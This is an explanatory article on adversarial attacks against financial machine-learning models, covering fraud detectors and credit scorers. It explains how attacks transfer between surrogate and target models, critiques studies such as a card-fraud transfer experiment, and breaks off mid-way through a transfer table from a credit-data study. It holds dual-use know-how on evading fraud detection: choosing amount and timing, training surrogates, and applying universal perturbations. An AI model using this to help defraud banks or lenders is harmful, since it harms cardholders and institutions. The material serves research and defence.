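# Adversarial attacks on financial AI: transfer between models and survival as systems change

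## What does it mean for an attack on a financial model to carry over?

An adversarial attack on a financial model is an attempt to make it give a wrong answer by altering its input data. A fraudster may choose the amount and time of a payment so that a bank's detector classifies it as the cardholder's own. Loan applicants, traders and people who plant false news can try the same on the models that process their material. Researchers demonstrated the weakness in spam filters in 2004 and in image-recognition neural networks around 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025). Fraud detection has had much less attention. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) found only a few papers on it and noted that researchers had designed most attacks of any kind against static systems. A bank's detector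 keeps changing, and another bank may use a different one, so an attack that succeeds in the laboratory may not work on another model or on the same bank's model a month later.

### One payment through a fraud detector

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a €300 phone from a web shop late on a Tuesday. The payment request contains only the card, the merchant, the amount, the date and the time. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs handles such a request.

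A card payment first goes through routine checks on the card's status, balance, spending limit and number of attempts. It then goes through blocking rules, which are short if-then statements that the bank's investigators write by hand, such as one that refuses internet purchases from unsecured sites. These rules use only the information in the request, not the customer's history. A payment that passes both sets of checks is authorised within milliseconds, before any learned model has scored it.

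Next the system adds aggregated features, which are values computed from earlier payments: the customer's average weekly spending, the number of payments that day, and the place of the last purchase. Hand-written rules and a classifier then score the enriched record. The rules give a high score to, say, a payment made within an hour of one on another continent. The classifier, trained on past payments with known outcomes, estimates the probability of fraud. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, this scoring happens in near real time, which is soon enough to block the card before the next purchase.

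A score becomes an alert when it passes a threshold. In the formal model of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the threshold depends on staffing. The classifier ranks the day's payments by risk, and investigators receive the k riskiest, where k is the number they have time to check. Real systems mostly raise alerts as payments arrive, but under a daily ranking the phone purchase could raise an alert on a quiet day but not on a busy one, even with the same score.

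The investigators call the cardholder, label the payment as fraudulent or genuine, and block the card if it was fraud. If a payment raises no alert and the cardholder does not complain within, for example, a month, the system treats it as genuine and adds it to the training data. A fraud that neither the detector nor the cardholder notices therefore becomes a training example of honest behaviour. The time between a decision and learning whether it was right is called the label delay. At the end of each day, the bank typically retrains the classifier on the investigators' new labels and on older payments whose waiting period has just ended. The bank's update policy sets how often it retrains and on which data.

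*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a payment into those the attacker controls (the amount, the hour and the choice of shop), those the attacker knows but cannot change (fixed details of the card), and those the attacker does not know. The unknown features include the cardholder's past payments and figures such as the recent number of frauds at a given terminal, which neither customers nor attackers can look up. The attacker also never sees the score, the threshold, the confidential rules or the retraining.

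Even an approval gives an attacker limited information. *FRAUD-RLA* models a detector that combines the rules and the classifier and returns its decision immediately. In the layered system above, however, an approval means only that the payment passed the first checks, and an investigator may still block the card the next morning.

Some studies assume that the attacker knows more. *FRAUD-RLA* reviews earlier attacks that assume malware on the victim's device lets the fraudster read past payments. *FRAUDability* (2023), a method for estimating how exposed individual users are to fraud, assumes an attacker who can take over accounts, watch their transactions and make new ones. Lunghi and colleagues object that infecting a device takes far more work than cloning a card, which limits how many such attacks one group can run. The objection seems fair for mass fraud but weaker when the targets are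 a few rich accounts.

Attackers have different ways to influence other financial models. A loan applicant supplies much of a credit model's input but usually gets one decision per application, and the lender learns the right answer only when the borrower repays or defaults. An attacker targeting a trading model has to act through the market. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment on order-book forecasts in which the attacker could only add orders, in whole numbers and within a capital budget, and could not change prices directly. In that setting, the correct forecast is known as soon as the market moves. An attacker targeting a language model that reads news can alter the text, and a single doctored headline can reach many firms' models at once.

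### Evasion, feasibility and the stand-in model

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of decision so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a thief adjusts a payment to get past a fraud detector. The alteration is called a perturbation. A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts the data on which the bank trains or retrains the model. In a 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues considered it very hard to poison a fraud detector, because a bank processes so many payments that a gang could hardly inject enough to affect the model. They added that poisoning may be easier where retraining gives extra weight to recent data.

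A perturbation is feasible if the attacker could make it in practice and it respects the rules that link the features. Suppose again that the purchase is a €300 phone, and that the cardholder has already made nine payments this week averaging €40. The phone raises the weekly average to €66. An attack that treats the amount and the average as independent might cut the amount to €100 and leave the average at €66. That combination is impossible because a €100 payment would make the average €46. A sound experiment changes the raw payment and then recomputes every feature that depends on it. This makes the attacker's search much harder, and Lunghi and colleagues suspect that attackers often cannot find raw payments that reproduce a successful change in the features. NIST reports the same problem in network security, where methods from continuous domains such as images produced inputs that could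 not occur.

Perturbation size also means something different for financial models. In image research, a perturbation is kept small so that a person will not notice it. *FRAUD-RLA* drops this requirement because investigators look at only a few suspicious payments. That is reasonable for payments that raise no alert, but if a payment does raise one, an investigator will see its details.

An attacker without access to the target, the model they want to fool, can train a surrogate model on similar data, find perturbations that fool the surrogate, and submit the perturbed inputs to the target. The attack transfers if those inputs also fool the target. According to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), an input that the surrogate only barely misclassifies will rarely fool the target. The attacker does better to push the input well past the surrogate's decision boundary,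 as far as the budget for changes allows. A transfer rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the perturbation size, and a good experiment measures it at several sizes.

Some attackers look for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that fools a model on many inputs, including inputs not yet seen. The most common defense against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

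Results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the target. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. *FRAUDability* divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. It studies a grey-box attacker who knows the feature set and the algorithm but not the training data or parameters. This attacker trains a surrogate model on a dataset from a similar store or platform, and uses its parameters as estimates of the target's.

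Researchers use "black-box" to mean different things. According to Lunghi and colleagues, Carminati and colleagues applied the term to an attacker of a banking fraud detector who had the card's past payments and a dataset resembling the bank's. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of work on images, reserves the term for an attacker who can observe only the model's outputs. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore differ simply because one attacker had data and the other could query the model.

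### Two questions and two rates

An attack transfers if it works on one model and also on another at the same date. It persists if it keeps working on the same system over time, despite any retraining, new rules or concept drift (change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers). The two are easy to confuse because, as *FRAUD-RLA* points out, the data behind a surrogate may be old or come from another institution. If an attack built on old data from a different bank fails, the cause could be the different bank or the passage of time, and an experiment that varies both at once cannot separate their effects.

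Suppose an experimenter attempts N attacks. Of these, S fool the surrogate, T fool the target and B fool both. There are two transfer rates in use:

transfer rate over all attempts = T / N

transfer rate over surrogate successes = B / S

For persistence, let W be the number of attacks that worked at the first date, and L the number of those that still work at the later one:

persistence = L / W

The choice of denominator can double the reported transfer rate. Suppose that of 1,000 altered frauds, 400 fool the surrogate, 240 fool the target and 200 fool both. The transfer rate is 24% if measured over all attempts (240 of 1,000), but 50% if measured over those that fool the surrogate (200 of 400). A bank can use the first figure to estimate how much of a campaign would get through, while a researcher can use the second to measure how closely the two models' mistakes agree.

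Neither figure by itself shows that the attack had any effect, because every detector misses some frauds. The first control is therefore the model's error on clean inputs. If the model misses 15% of the same frauds when they are unaltered, the attack has added at most nine points to the overall rate. Alternatively, the experimenter can start only from frauds that the target catches unaltered. The second control is the model's error under random changes of the same size. If random shifts in amount and time, within the same feasible limits, let 18% of the frauds through, then only six points can be credited to designing the changes on the surrogate, and the other three points come from altering the payments at all.

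For the rate over surrogate successes, the experimenter has to compute both controls on the same 400 payments, because a fraud that fools one model is probably easy to miss. The controls matter even more for price forecasts. A model that predicts the direction of a price correctly 55% of the time is already wrong on 45% of clean inputs, so a "transfer rate" of 50% against it would be barely above its error rate without an attack.

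A test of persistence needs both controls again at the later date. A stale detector misses more fraud of every kind, so old attacks will seem to survive when the model has merely got worse. The thief also cannot submit last month's payment again under last month's conditions, because the card's history has changed, along with every aggregated feature. A test can replay the stored feature values, resubmit the same raw payment with the new history, or apply the same recipe to new payments. These could give quite different results, and the last is closest to what a fraudster would do. Running the attack against an unchanged copy of the old model as well would show how much of any decline is due to retraining.

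Both rates also count payments without accounting for their value. The simulated attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* earns one point per accepted payment, whatever the amount, so ten accepted €2 purchases would score the same as ten €2,000 ones.

### The open questions in the 2026 survey

Zeng and colleagues treat it as an open question whether attacks transfer between models and whether they survive as systems change. They compare two attacks that compute a perturbation from the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Gallagher and colleagues shifted the numbers in 30-day windows of stock data by amounts consistent with ordinary daily volatility. Fursov and colleagues altered one or two records in a customer's sequence of transactions. Zeng and colleagues contrast the gradual damage of the first attack with the abrupt flips of the second.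 They write that no effective defences exist against either approach, and that "cross-model generalisation, dynamic adaptation, and robustness to real-time financial system evolution" remain unsettled.

In context, this remark is about two lines of work, not the whole field, though a similar one follows the survey's discussion of poisoning through altered features, and the survey's conclusion calls persistent manipulation across updates "insufficiently understood". The survey's details need some care, because it credits Fursov and colleagues with a stock-price attack in one subsection and with the transaction attack in the next, citing the same reference for both.

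Transfer remains an open question, but it has been studied. The same survey reports attacks that transferred from an imitation trading agent to the real target, and from one type of fraud classifier to another. It has less on whether evasion attacks persist. Its comparison tables include an entry for persistence for poisoning attacks, but not for evasion attacks.

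## Why would an input crafted against one model fool another?

Two models that learn the same task from similar data tend to weight the same features in the same direction, so a change that lowers one model's fraud score usually lowers the other's too, though by less. For models that add up weighted features, a short calculation gives the exact drop in the second model's score, and most theories of transfer build on this calculation. Researchers have tested these theories mainly on handwritten digits and malware, so applying them to payments and loans takes some care.

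### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a cost, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the cost. The gradient gives the direction and steepness of that increase for each feature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the direction and moving every feature by the same amount e. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

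perturbed input = x + e × sign(gradient of the cost at x)

The sign is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. If the loss rises roughly in a straight line near x, no other change that moves each feature by at most e raises the loss more. The method is exact for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits, and 99% after FGSM moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white.

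Much of that power comes from the number of pixels. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the weighted sum moves by e × m × n, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. A digit image has 784 pixels, while the credit-scoring dataset in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) has 28 features. With the same e and average weight, the effect would be 28 times smaller, so an attacker would probably need to change each feature of a credit model's input more.

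### Transfer between two linear models

Suppose a fraud detector's score is a weighted sum of a payment's features. The target's weights are w and the surrogate's are v. To lower the surrogate's score as far as possible, the attacker moves each feature by e against the sign of its weight in v. The same change has this effect on the target:

fall in the target's score = e × (w₁ × sign(v₁) + w₂ × sign(v₂) + …)

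The target's score falls by e times the dot product of its weights with the signs of the surrogate's weights. Changing a feature lowers the score as much as a direct attack would if the feature's weight has the same sign in both models, but raises it if the signs differ.

Suppose the surrogate's weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the target's are (1.5, −0.5, −1) and e = 0.5. The signs of the surrogate's weights are (+, −, +), and their dot product with the target's weights is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the transferred attack lowers the target's score by 0.5. An attacker who knew the target's weights could lower it by 1.5 with a direct attack. A payment that scores 0.4 above the threshold would therefore get through with either attack, but one that scores 0.8 above it would get through only with the direct attack.

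| Perturbation (e = 0.5) | Fall in surrogate's score | Fall in target's score |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the target | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| FGSM on the surrogate | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| FGSM on the surrogate, first two features only | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| FGSM on the surrogate, last two features only | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The third feature causes the failure. The surrogate gives it little weight, but FGSM moves every feature by the same amount regardless of weight. An attacker who had left it alone would have got both payments through. The last row is more relevant to fraud. If the first feature comes from the cardholder's history, a thief cannot change it, and the best change to the other two lowers the surrogate's score by 0.75 but raises the target's by 0.25. Two models that agree well overall can still disagree on the few features an attacker controls.

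Guessing also does surprisingly well here. Of the eight ways to choose three signs, three lower the target's score by more than 0.4, and two of those lower it by more than 0.8. Random signs would therefore get the second payment through in a quarter of attempts, while the surrogate's attack never does. With hundreds of features, the random changes mostly cancel out, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum. A model with a dozen features is closer to the toy example, so the control for random changes is more important in finance than in image research.

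The calculation does not explain why two models should have similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the similarity follows from successful learning, because a model that generalises should end up with roughly the same weights when trained on another sample of the same data. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of the 3s and 7s. The 2014 paper extended the idea to neural networks, on the view that they behave mostly like linear models. To test this, the researchers crafted inputs against a deep network and examined the cases where a second model also made a mistake. In those cases, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which gives confident answers only near certain learned points, chose it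 54.3% of the time. These results are decent evidence for a shared linear component, though the researchers accept that it does not explain every transferred mistake.

### From weights to gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extend the same calculation to models that have no single set of weights. Close to a given input, a smooth model's loss (its cost on that one input) changes almost linearly, with the gradient playing the part of the weights. If e now limits the overall length of the perturbation and not the change to each feature, the attacker does best to move along the surrogate's gradient. The effect on the target is then approximately:

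rise in the target's loss = e × length of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

The length of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is at that input, whatever surrogate the attacker has. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's measures how well they align. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions.

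In the three-feature example, the two models' gradients are proportional to their weights and have a cosine similarity of 0.70. An attack that moves each feature in proportion to its weight achieves 70% of the effect of a direct attack when transferred, compared with 33% for FGSM, because it barely changes the third feature. The similarity of two models therefore depends partly on which perturbations the experimenter allows.

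Transfer also depends on the variance of the surrogate's loss, which the formula does not cover. An attack usually takes many small steps, each increasing the surrogate's loss. If the surrogate is complicated, its loss has many small peaks that would move if the attacker trained it on a different sample. An attack that stops on one of these peaks has found a quirk of the surrogate that the target probably does not share. Demontis and colleagues measure this variance by training the surrogate on several samples from the same source and calculating how much its loss varies at a fixed input.

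The researchers tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For the digits, the surrogate and the target learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. They trained a smoother and a more complicated version of each type of model. The smoother targets were harder to fool, and the smoother surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference. Attacks also transferred better, relative to a direct attack, between models with better-aligned gradients, and the correlation was statistically significant.

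This suggests that a thief could do well with a simple surrogate and a modest amount of similar data. But attacks crafted on the smoother models needed larger perturbations, which may be hard to carry out when the features are amounts of money or time. The attackers in these experiments also knew the target's features. With images, that just means knowing that the input is pixels, but a bank keeps its aggregated features confidential.

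### Different types of model, shared directions

Attacks can transfer between models of different types. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five types of classifier on handwritten digits and tested the attacks crafted on each against the others. Of all the inputs crafted on a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin) misclassified 91% and a decision tree 87%.

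The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying 47% to 89% of the adversarial images depending on the surrogate. The neural network was the least vulnerable, at 1% to 38%. A majority vote of all five models still got up to 44% wrong. Gradient alignment cannot explain this asymmetry, since the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever one the attacker starts from. The difference has to come from the target's vulnerability or the surrogate's loss. Some of it may also come from the experiment's design, because the attack on the decision tree changed the images only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did.

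*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many independent directions fool two models at once. For each digit, the researchers built perturbations at right angles to one another, each pointing partly along the surrogate's gradient. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition, an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate and 2 also fooled the target.

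The number of such directions cannot exceed the number of features the attacker can change. A thief who controls only the amount, the hour and the shop has at most three, so these large shared spaces probably do not exist for card payments.

The same study helps explain why an attack transfers better if it goes well past the surrogate's decision boundary. In the direction of an attack, an ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from a digit. The boundary of a second network, protected by adversarial training, was 0.63 units away from the first network's boundary. The study's perturbations were up to 5 units long, more than enough to cross both.

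Some transferable attacks need no surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average images of a 3 and a 7 and used it to shift each digit towards the opposite class. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. The fraud equivalent would be to make every stolen-card purchase resemble the average honest payment, although that average differs between cardholders.

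They also built a case in which transfer fails. On the original images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time, counting only attacks that fooled the surrogate on digits both models had classified correctly. The researchers then added two pixels to the centre of each image, with the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model ignored them, but the quadratic model could multiply them to tell the digits apart perfectly. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks no longer transferred between them.

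A payment dataset could contain similar patterns. Suppose large purchases are suspicious at night and small ones during the day. A linear model that uses the amount and the hour separately would miss this pattern, but a decision tree could learn it. An attack crafted on the linear model would then find the combination of amount and hour that fools the tree only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether attacks fail to transfer for this reason on any real dataset.

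### What changes with trees and tables

Banks and lenders mostly work with tables, in which each row is a payment or an application and each column is a feature. Decision trees and combinations of trees compete strongly with neural networks on such data, as Djilani and colleagues note. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above €250. Its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM no direction in which to change the input. An attacker can still craft the input on a smooth surrogate and submit it to the tree.

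Whether an altered payment fools a decision tree depends on where the tree's thresholds lie. If a tree treats payments above €250 as fraud, cutting a €300 purchase to €260 doesn't change the result, but cutting it to €240 does. Another bank's tree with a threshold of €200 would still flag the €240 payment, even if the two trees were otherwise identical. A random forest combines many trees, so its score changes in smaller steps and behaves more like a slope over a large change in the input.

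Demontis and colleagues found random forests easy to fool when classifying digits but hard to fool when detecting malware. In the digit experiment, small perturbations crafted on most other models also fooled the forest. The researchers found one tree that tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Tree-learning algorithms choose their thresholds from values in the data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can get a threshold very close to black. Because the attack changed almost every pixel, it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through the trees. In the malware experiment, the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features. So few changes rarely affected all the trees, which made the forest much more robust.

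Card payments seem to fall between the digit and malware cases. A thief controls only a few raw features, which resembles the malware case. But lowering the amount also changes every aggregated feature that depends on it, so it can affect many of the trees in the forest. How many depends on the bank's features and cannot be inferred from the digit and malware experiments.

Categorical features cause a different problem. A model may represent the type of shop as a set of columns, with a 1 for the right type and 0 for the rest. FGSM could turn a grocery purchase into 0.7 of a grocery and 0.3 of an electronics shop. The attacker has to round this to a real shop, which may cancel the change or make it much larger than intended. Attacks can still transfer when features are discrete. Tramèr and colleagues applied their shift between class averages to malware data and rounded every feature to 0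 or 1. Their models had scored above 94% on this task, but changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

Attacks on tabular data also have to respect the rules that link the columns. The credit data used by Djilani and colleagues have nine such rules. One of their attacks follows the gradient but subtracts a penalty for each broken rule, and after every step it moves the input back to a valid combination. Another uses no gradient and instead evolves a population of altered inputs, favouring those that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. Moving an input back to a valid combination may matter for transfer, because it can turn the attack away from the surrogate's gradient. Alignment measured on the raw gradients would then be a poor guide to how well the attack transfers.

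A tree-based model's lack of gradients does not protect it from an attacker who can query it directly. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that uses only a model's decisions and reports success rates often above 95% across several types of tabular model. The attack assumes access to the target's answers and does not rely on transfer from another model.

### Shared features and shared training

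Two banks can use the same type of model and still prepare their data differently. Suppose one bank divides amounts by a standard deviation of €100 and the other takes their natural logarithm. Cutting a payment from €300 to €150 moves the first bank's feature by 1.5 and the second's by 0.69. Cutting one from €3,000 to €2,850 also moves the first bank's feature by 1.5, but the second's by only 0.05. Even with identical weights, the two models would react differently to the same €150 cut.

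Missing features could matter even more. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models that learn from separate, independent sets of features. An attack designed specifically for one model changes none of the features the other uses, so it cannot transfer. An attack crafted on a model with all the features could still fool both. This suggests that attacks may transfer more easily between two different types of model with the same features than between two forests with different features. But the thought experiment covers only the extreme case, and real banks' models have some features in common, such as the amount, but not others.

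Image research gives mixed support for the idea that features matter more than architecture for transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes that transfer depends mainly on the pairing of surrogate and target. A shared backbone, the main network that extracts features from an image, mattered most for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) argues that feature engineering is no defence against attacks crafted on neural networks. If that also held for tabular data, a bank could not rely on unusual features to keep attacks out, although its features can draw on information that the attacker's surrogate lacks.

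The deepfake study also warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the two models rather than a robust target. This could be true of results such as the 0.6% transfer rate in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which was measured over all crafted inputs for one pair of models. Inputs crafted against another surrogate might have fooled the same target more often.

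Other recent work finds that defences can make models more alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), ordinary classifiers showed almost no similarity in which parts of the input they were sensitive to, and attacks transferred weakly between them. Classifiers with adversarial training were consistently similar, even across architectures, and a standard attack transferred between them about as well as one designed for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that, among 36 image models, those with adversarial training also make better surrogates. Both results fit the idea that transfer depends on alignment. The weak transfer between ordinary classifiers is harder to reconcile with the high rates that Papernot and colleagues found, though different models may learn more similar solutions for simple digits than for harder images.

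Another explanation is that transfer comes from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, argues that models learn patterns that predict the right answer but are easy for an attacker to change. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that this would account for transfer between architectures, since any model trained on the data could learn the same patterns. This explanation is compatible with gradient alignment, because the data would explain why the gradients align. In credit data, one of these easily changed patterns might be a field that predicts repayment only because applicants have had no motive to misstate it.

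### Which explanations have financial evidence?

Researchers still use much the same explanations. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to alignment with a model's weights and to model complexity. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites gradient similarity and smoothness. Some newer refinements do not carry over easily to tables. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) splits the surrogate's gradient into a part that transfers and a part specific to the surrogate, and locates the second part mostly in the high frequencies, which carry an image's fine detail. A loan application has no equivalent of fine detail because its columns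 have no natural order.

The main experiments on gradient alignment, shared directions and transfer between model types used digits, malware and faces. Financial studies have concentrated on whether attacks transfer rather than why. Djilani and colleagues, whose three datasets include the credit data, report that attacks crafted on a pretrained neural network for tabular data also fooled random forests and boosted trees and, to a lesser extent, other neural networks. This result seems to count against the idea that similar architectures share the most weaknesses, though it could equally mean that the trees were easier to fool. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) examines transfer in card-fraud detection. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, treats transferability as one of eight practical considerations, alongside feasibility and awareness of defences.

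A transfer rate on credit data is not enough to establish which explanation is right, because shared features, aligned gradients and a fragile target would all raise it. A lender with several differentiable models could distinguish between these explanations with fairly little computation. Demontis and colleagues point out that gradient alignment can be calculated without simulating any attack. The lender could calculate it over only the features an applicant can change, then check whether better-aligned pairs of models have higher transfer rates. Tree models have no gradients to align, so the lender would have to compare their scores before and after actual changes to an application.

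## Do attacks carry over between fraud and credit models?

Attacks carry over between fraud and credit models, including between models of different types, but how often depends heavily on what the surrogate and the target have in common. A 2025 experiment on card payments reported a transfer rate of 94%, but its two models were trained on the same data and features, and a thief would struggle to make the changes its attack used. Transfer rates were mostly lower in experiments where the models shared less or the attacker faced stricter limits.

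### The 94% transfer rate for card fraud

*Foe for Fraud* used a public dataset of 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013. Only 492 were frauds. To protect customers' confidentiality, the publishers replaced every feature except time and amount with 28 principal components, V1 to V28, each a weighted mixture of the original features. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 80% of the payments, with synthetic frauds added to balance the classes, and tested them on the other 20%.

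The logistic regression caught 92% of the unaltered frauds, though only 17% of its alerts were correct. The researchers then applied FGSM to the frauds it had caught, moving every feature by e = 2.2, and its recall (the share of frauds caught) fell to 56%. They submitted the 36 altered payments it missed to the random forest, which also missed 34 of them. This gives the 94%.

This rate counts only the altered frauds that fooled the surrogate, a logistic regression. A fifth of the dataset contains about 98 frauds, and the logistic regression caught roughly 90 of them before the attack, so the rate over all attempts is at least about 38%. It could be higher, because the researchers never tried the other 54 or so altered frauds on the forest. The sample is also small. Even if the 36 payments were a random sample of frauds that fool the surrogate, the true rate for such frauds could plausibly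 be anywhere between 82% and 98%.

The researchers report that recall stopped falling once e passed 2.2, which looks odd for a linear model. FGSM lowers a logistic regression's score by e times the sum of the absolute weights, so every fraud should get through once e is large enough. The researchers suggest that larger changes make a fraud look unrealistic, but the model's score doesn't depend on how realistic a payment is. Rounding may be the cause. The gradient is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of fraud, so if the software rounds that probability to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged. In that case, the frauds that seemed to resist the attack were never properly tested.

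The size of the changes is a bigger problem. FGSM added or subtracted 2.2 in every column, whatever its units. In the one altered payment that the researchers print in full, the time moved by 2.2 seconds and the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53. These changes are small because the attack used the same number for seconds, money and principal components, but the researchers take them as a sign that it targets abstract features. In the public data, the standard deviation is about 2.0 for V1, 1.0 for V12 and 0.3 for V28, so a shift of 2.2 is about one standard deviation for V1 but nearly seven for V28. The shift exceeds two standard deviations for most components. The printed payment ended up further from the average than before on most components.

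A thief could not choose these values anyway, because each component mixes many original features. The publishers kept the features and the mixing weights confidential, so nobody outside can check whether any real payment would produce the altered values. But because the signs of a logistic regression's gradient are the same for every fraud, the experiment in effect tested one universal perturbation, which would suit a thief.

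The study has no control for random changes. Shifts of several standard deviations in any direction could move many frauds into regions where the forest's training data contained only genuine payments. The researchers could have tested this by submitting the same frauds with the sign of each shift chosen at random.

The forest's errors cannot explain much of the result, although the published figures are inconsistent. The text reports a recall of 95% and a precision of 100% for the forest. The confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong answers for each class, instead shows all 96 frauds caught and five false alarms. The two agree if the matrix's rows and columns are swapped, which would mean the forest missed five of 101 frauds. In that case, it would have missed at most five of the 34 without any attack. But neither 96 nor 101 matches the 98 frauds that would be in the test set under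 a stratified split, which keeps the proportion of frauds the same in the training and test sets. The researchers may have divided the data differently for the two models.

This is fair evidence that a forest can share a linear model's weaknesses when both learn from the same data, but it gives little idea of how many frauds a thief could get past a bank.

### Attacks that obey the rules of a loan application

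Djilani and colleagues ran a much larger test on credit data, using about 1.2 million loans from the Lending Club platform. Borrowers failed to repay 20% of them. The attacker tries to alter the application for one of these bad loans so that a model predicts the borrower will repay. The altered application must stay within a distance of 0.5 from the original and obey the rules that link its columns, and the attacker cannot change 19 features that Lending Club controls.

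The main text describes the dataset as having 28 features and nine rules, but the appendix lists 47 features and ten rules. Of the 47 features, 19 are fixed, which leaves 28, so the main text's count may cover only the features that the attacker can change.

The researchers used two attacks that Simonetto and colleagues had designed for tabular data. The first, CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent), repeats a step like FGSM's ten times:

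next input = repair(clip(current input + step size × sign(gradient of (loss − penalties))))

Each penalty grows with the size of the rule violation. The clip function keeps the input within the distance limit, and the repair function restores a valid combination. CAPGD also adjusts its step size based on its progress.

The second attack, CAA (constrained adaptive attack), runs CAPGD and then 100 rounds of MOEVA, the slower search that evolves a population of altered applications. MOEVA needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on trees, which have no gradient for CAPGD to follow. Adding MOEVA also strengthens the attack on some networks, such as TabTransformer. CAPGD alone reduced TabTransformer's recall from 70.2% to 36.9%, and CAA reduced it to 5.6%.

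The study covers three families of models. The deep networks are RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME. The tree-based models are a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are networks already trained on synthetic tables. A lender gives such a model up to 10,000 past loans with known outcomes, called its context, along with each new application, rather than retraining it.

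The researchers used CAA to craft inputs on each model and submitted them to all nine. The table shows the percentage of bad loans each target still caught, averaged over five runs. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack, and bold marks inputs crafted on the target itself.

| Crafted on | VIME | RLN | TabTransformer | TabNet | STG | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
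| Unaltered loans | 67.1 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| VIME | **2.8** | 7.6 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| RLN | 7.9 | **0.0** | 14.1 | 5.5 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| TabTransformer | 20.5 | 8.4 | **5.6** | 13.8 | 59.8 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| TabNet | 47.2 | 12.3 | 52.1 | **0.3** | 65.1 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
| STG | 56.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 58.9 | **52.6** | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
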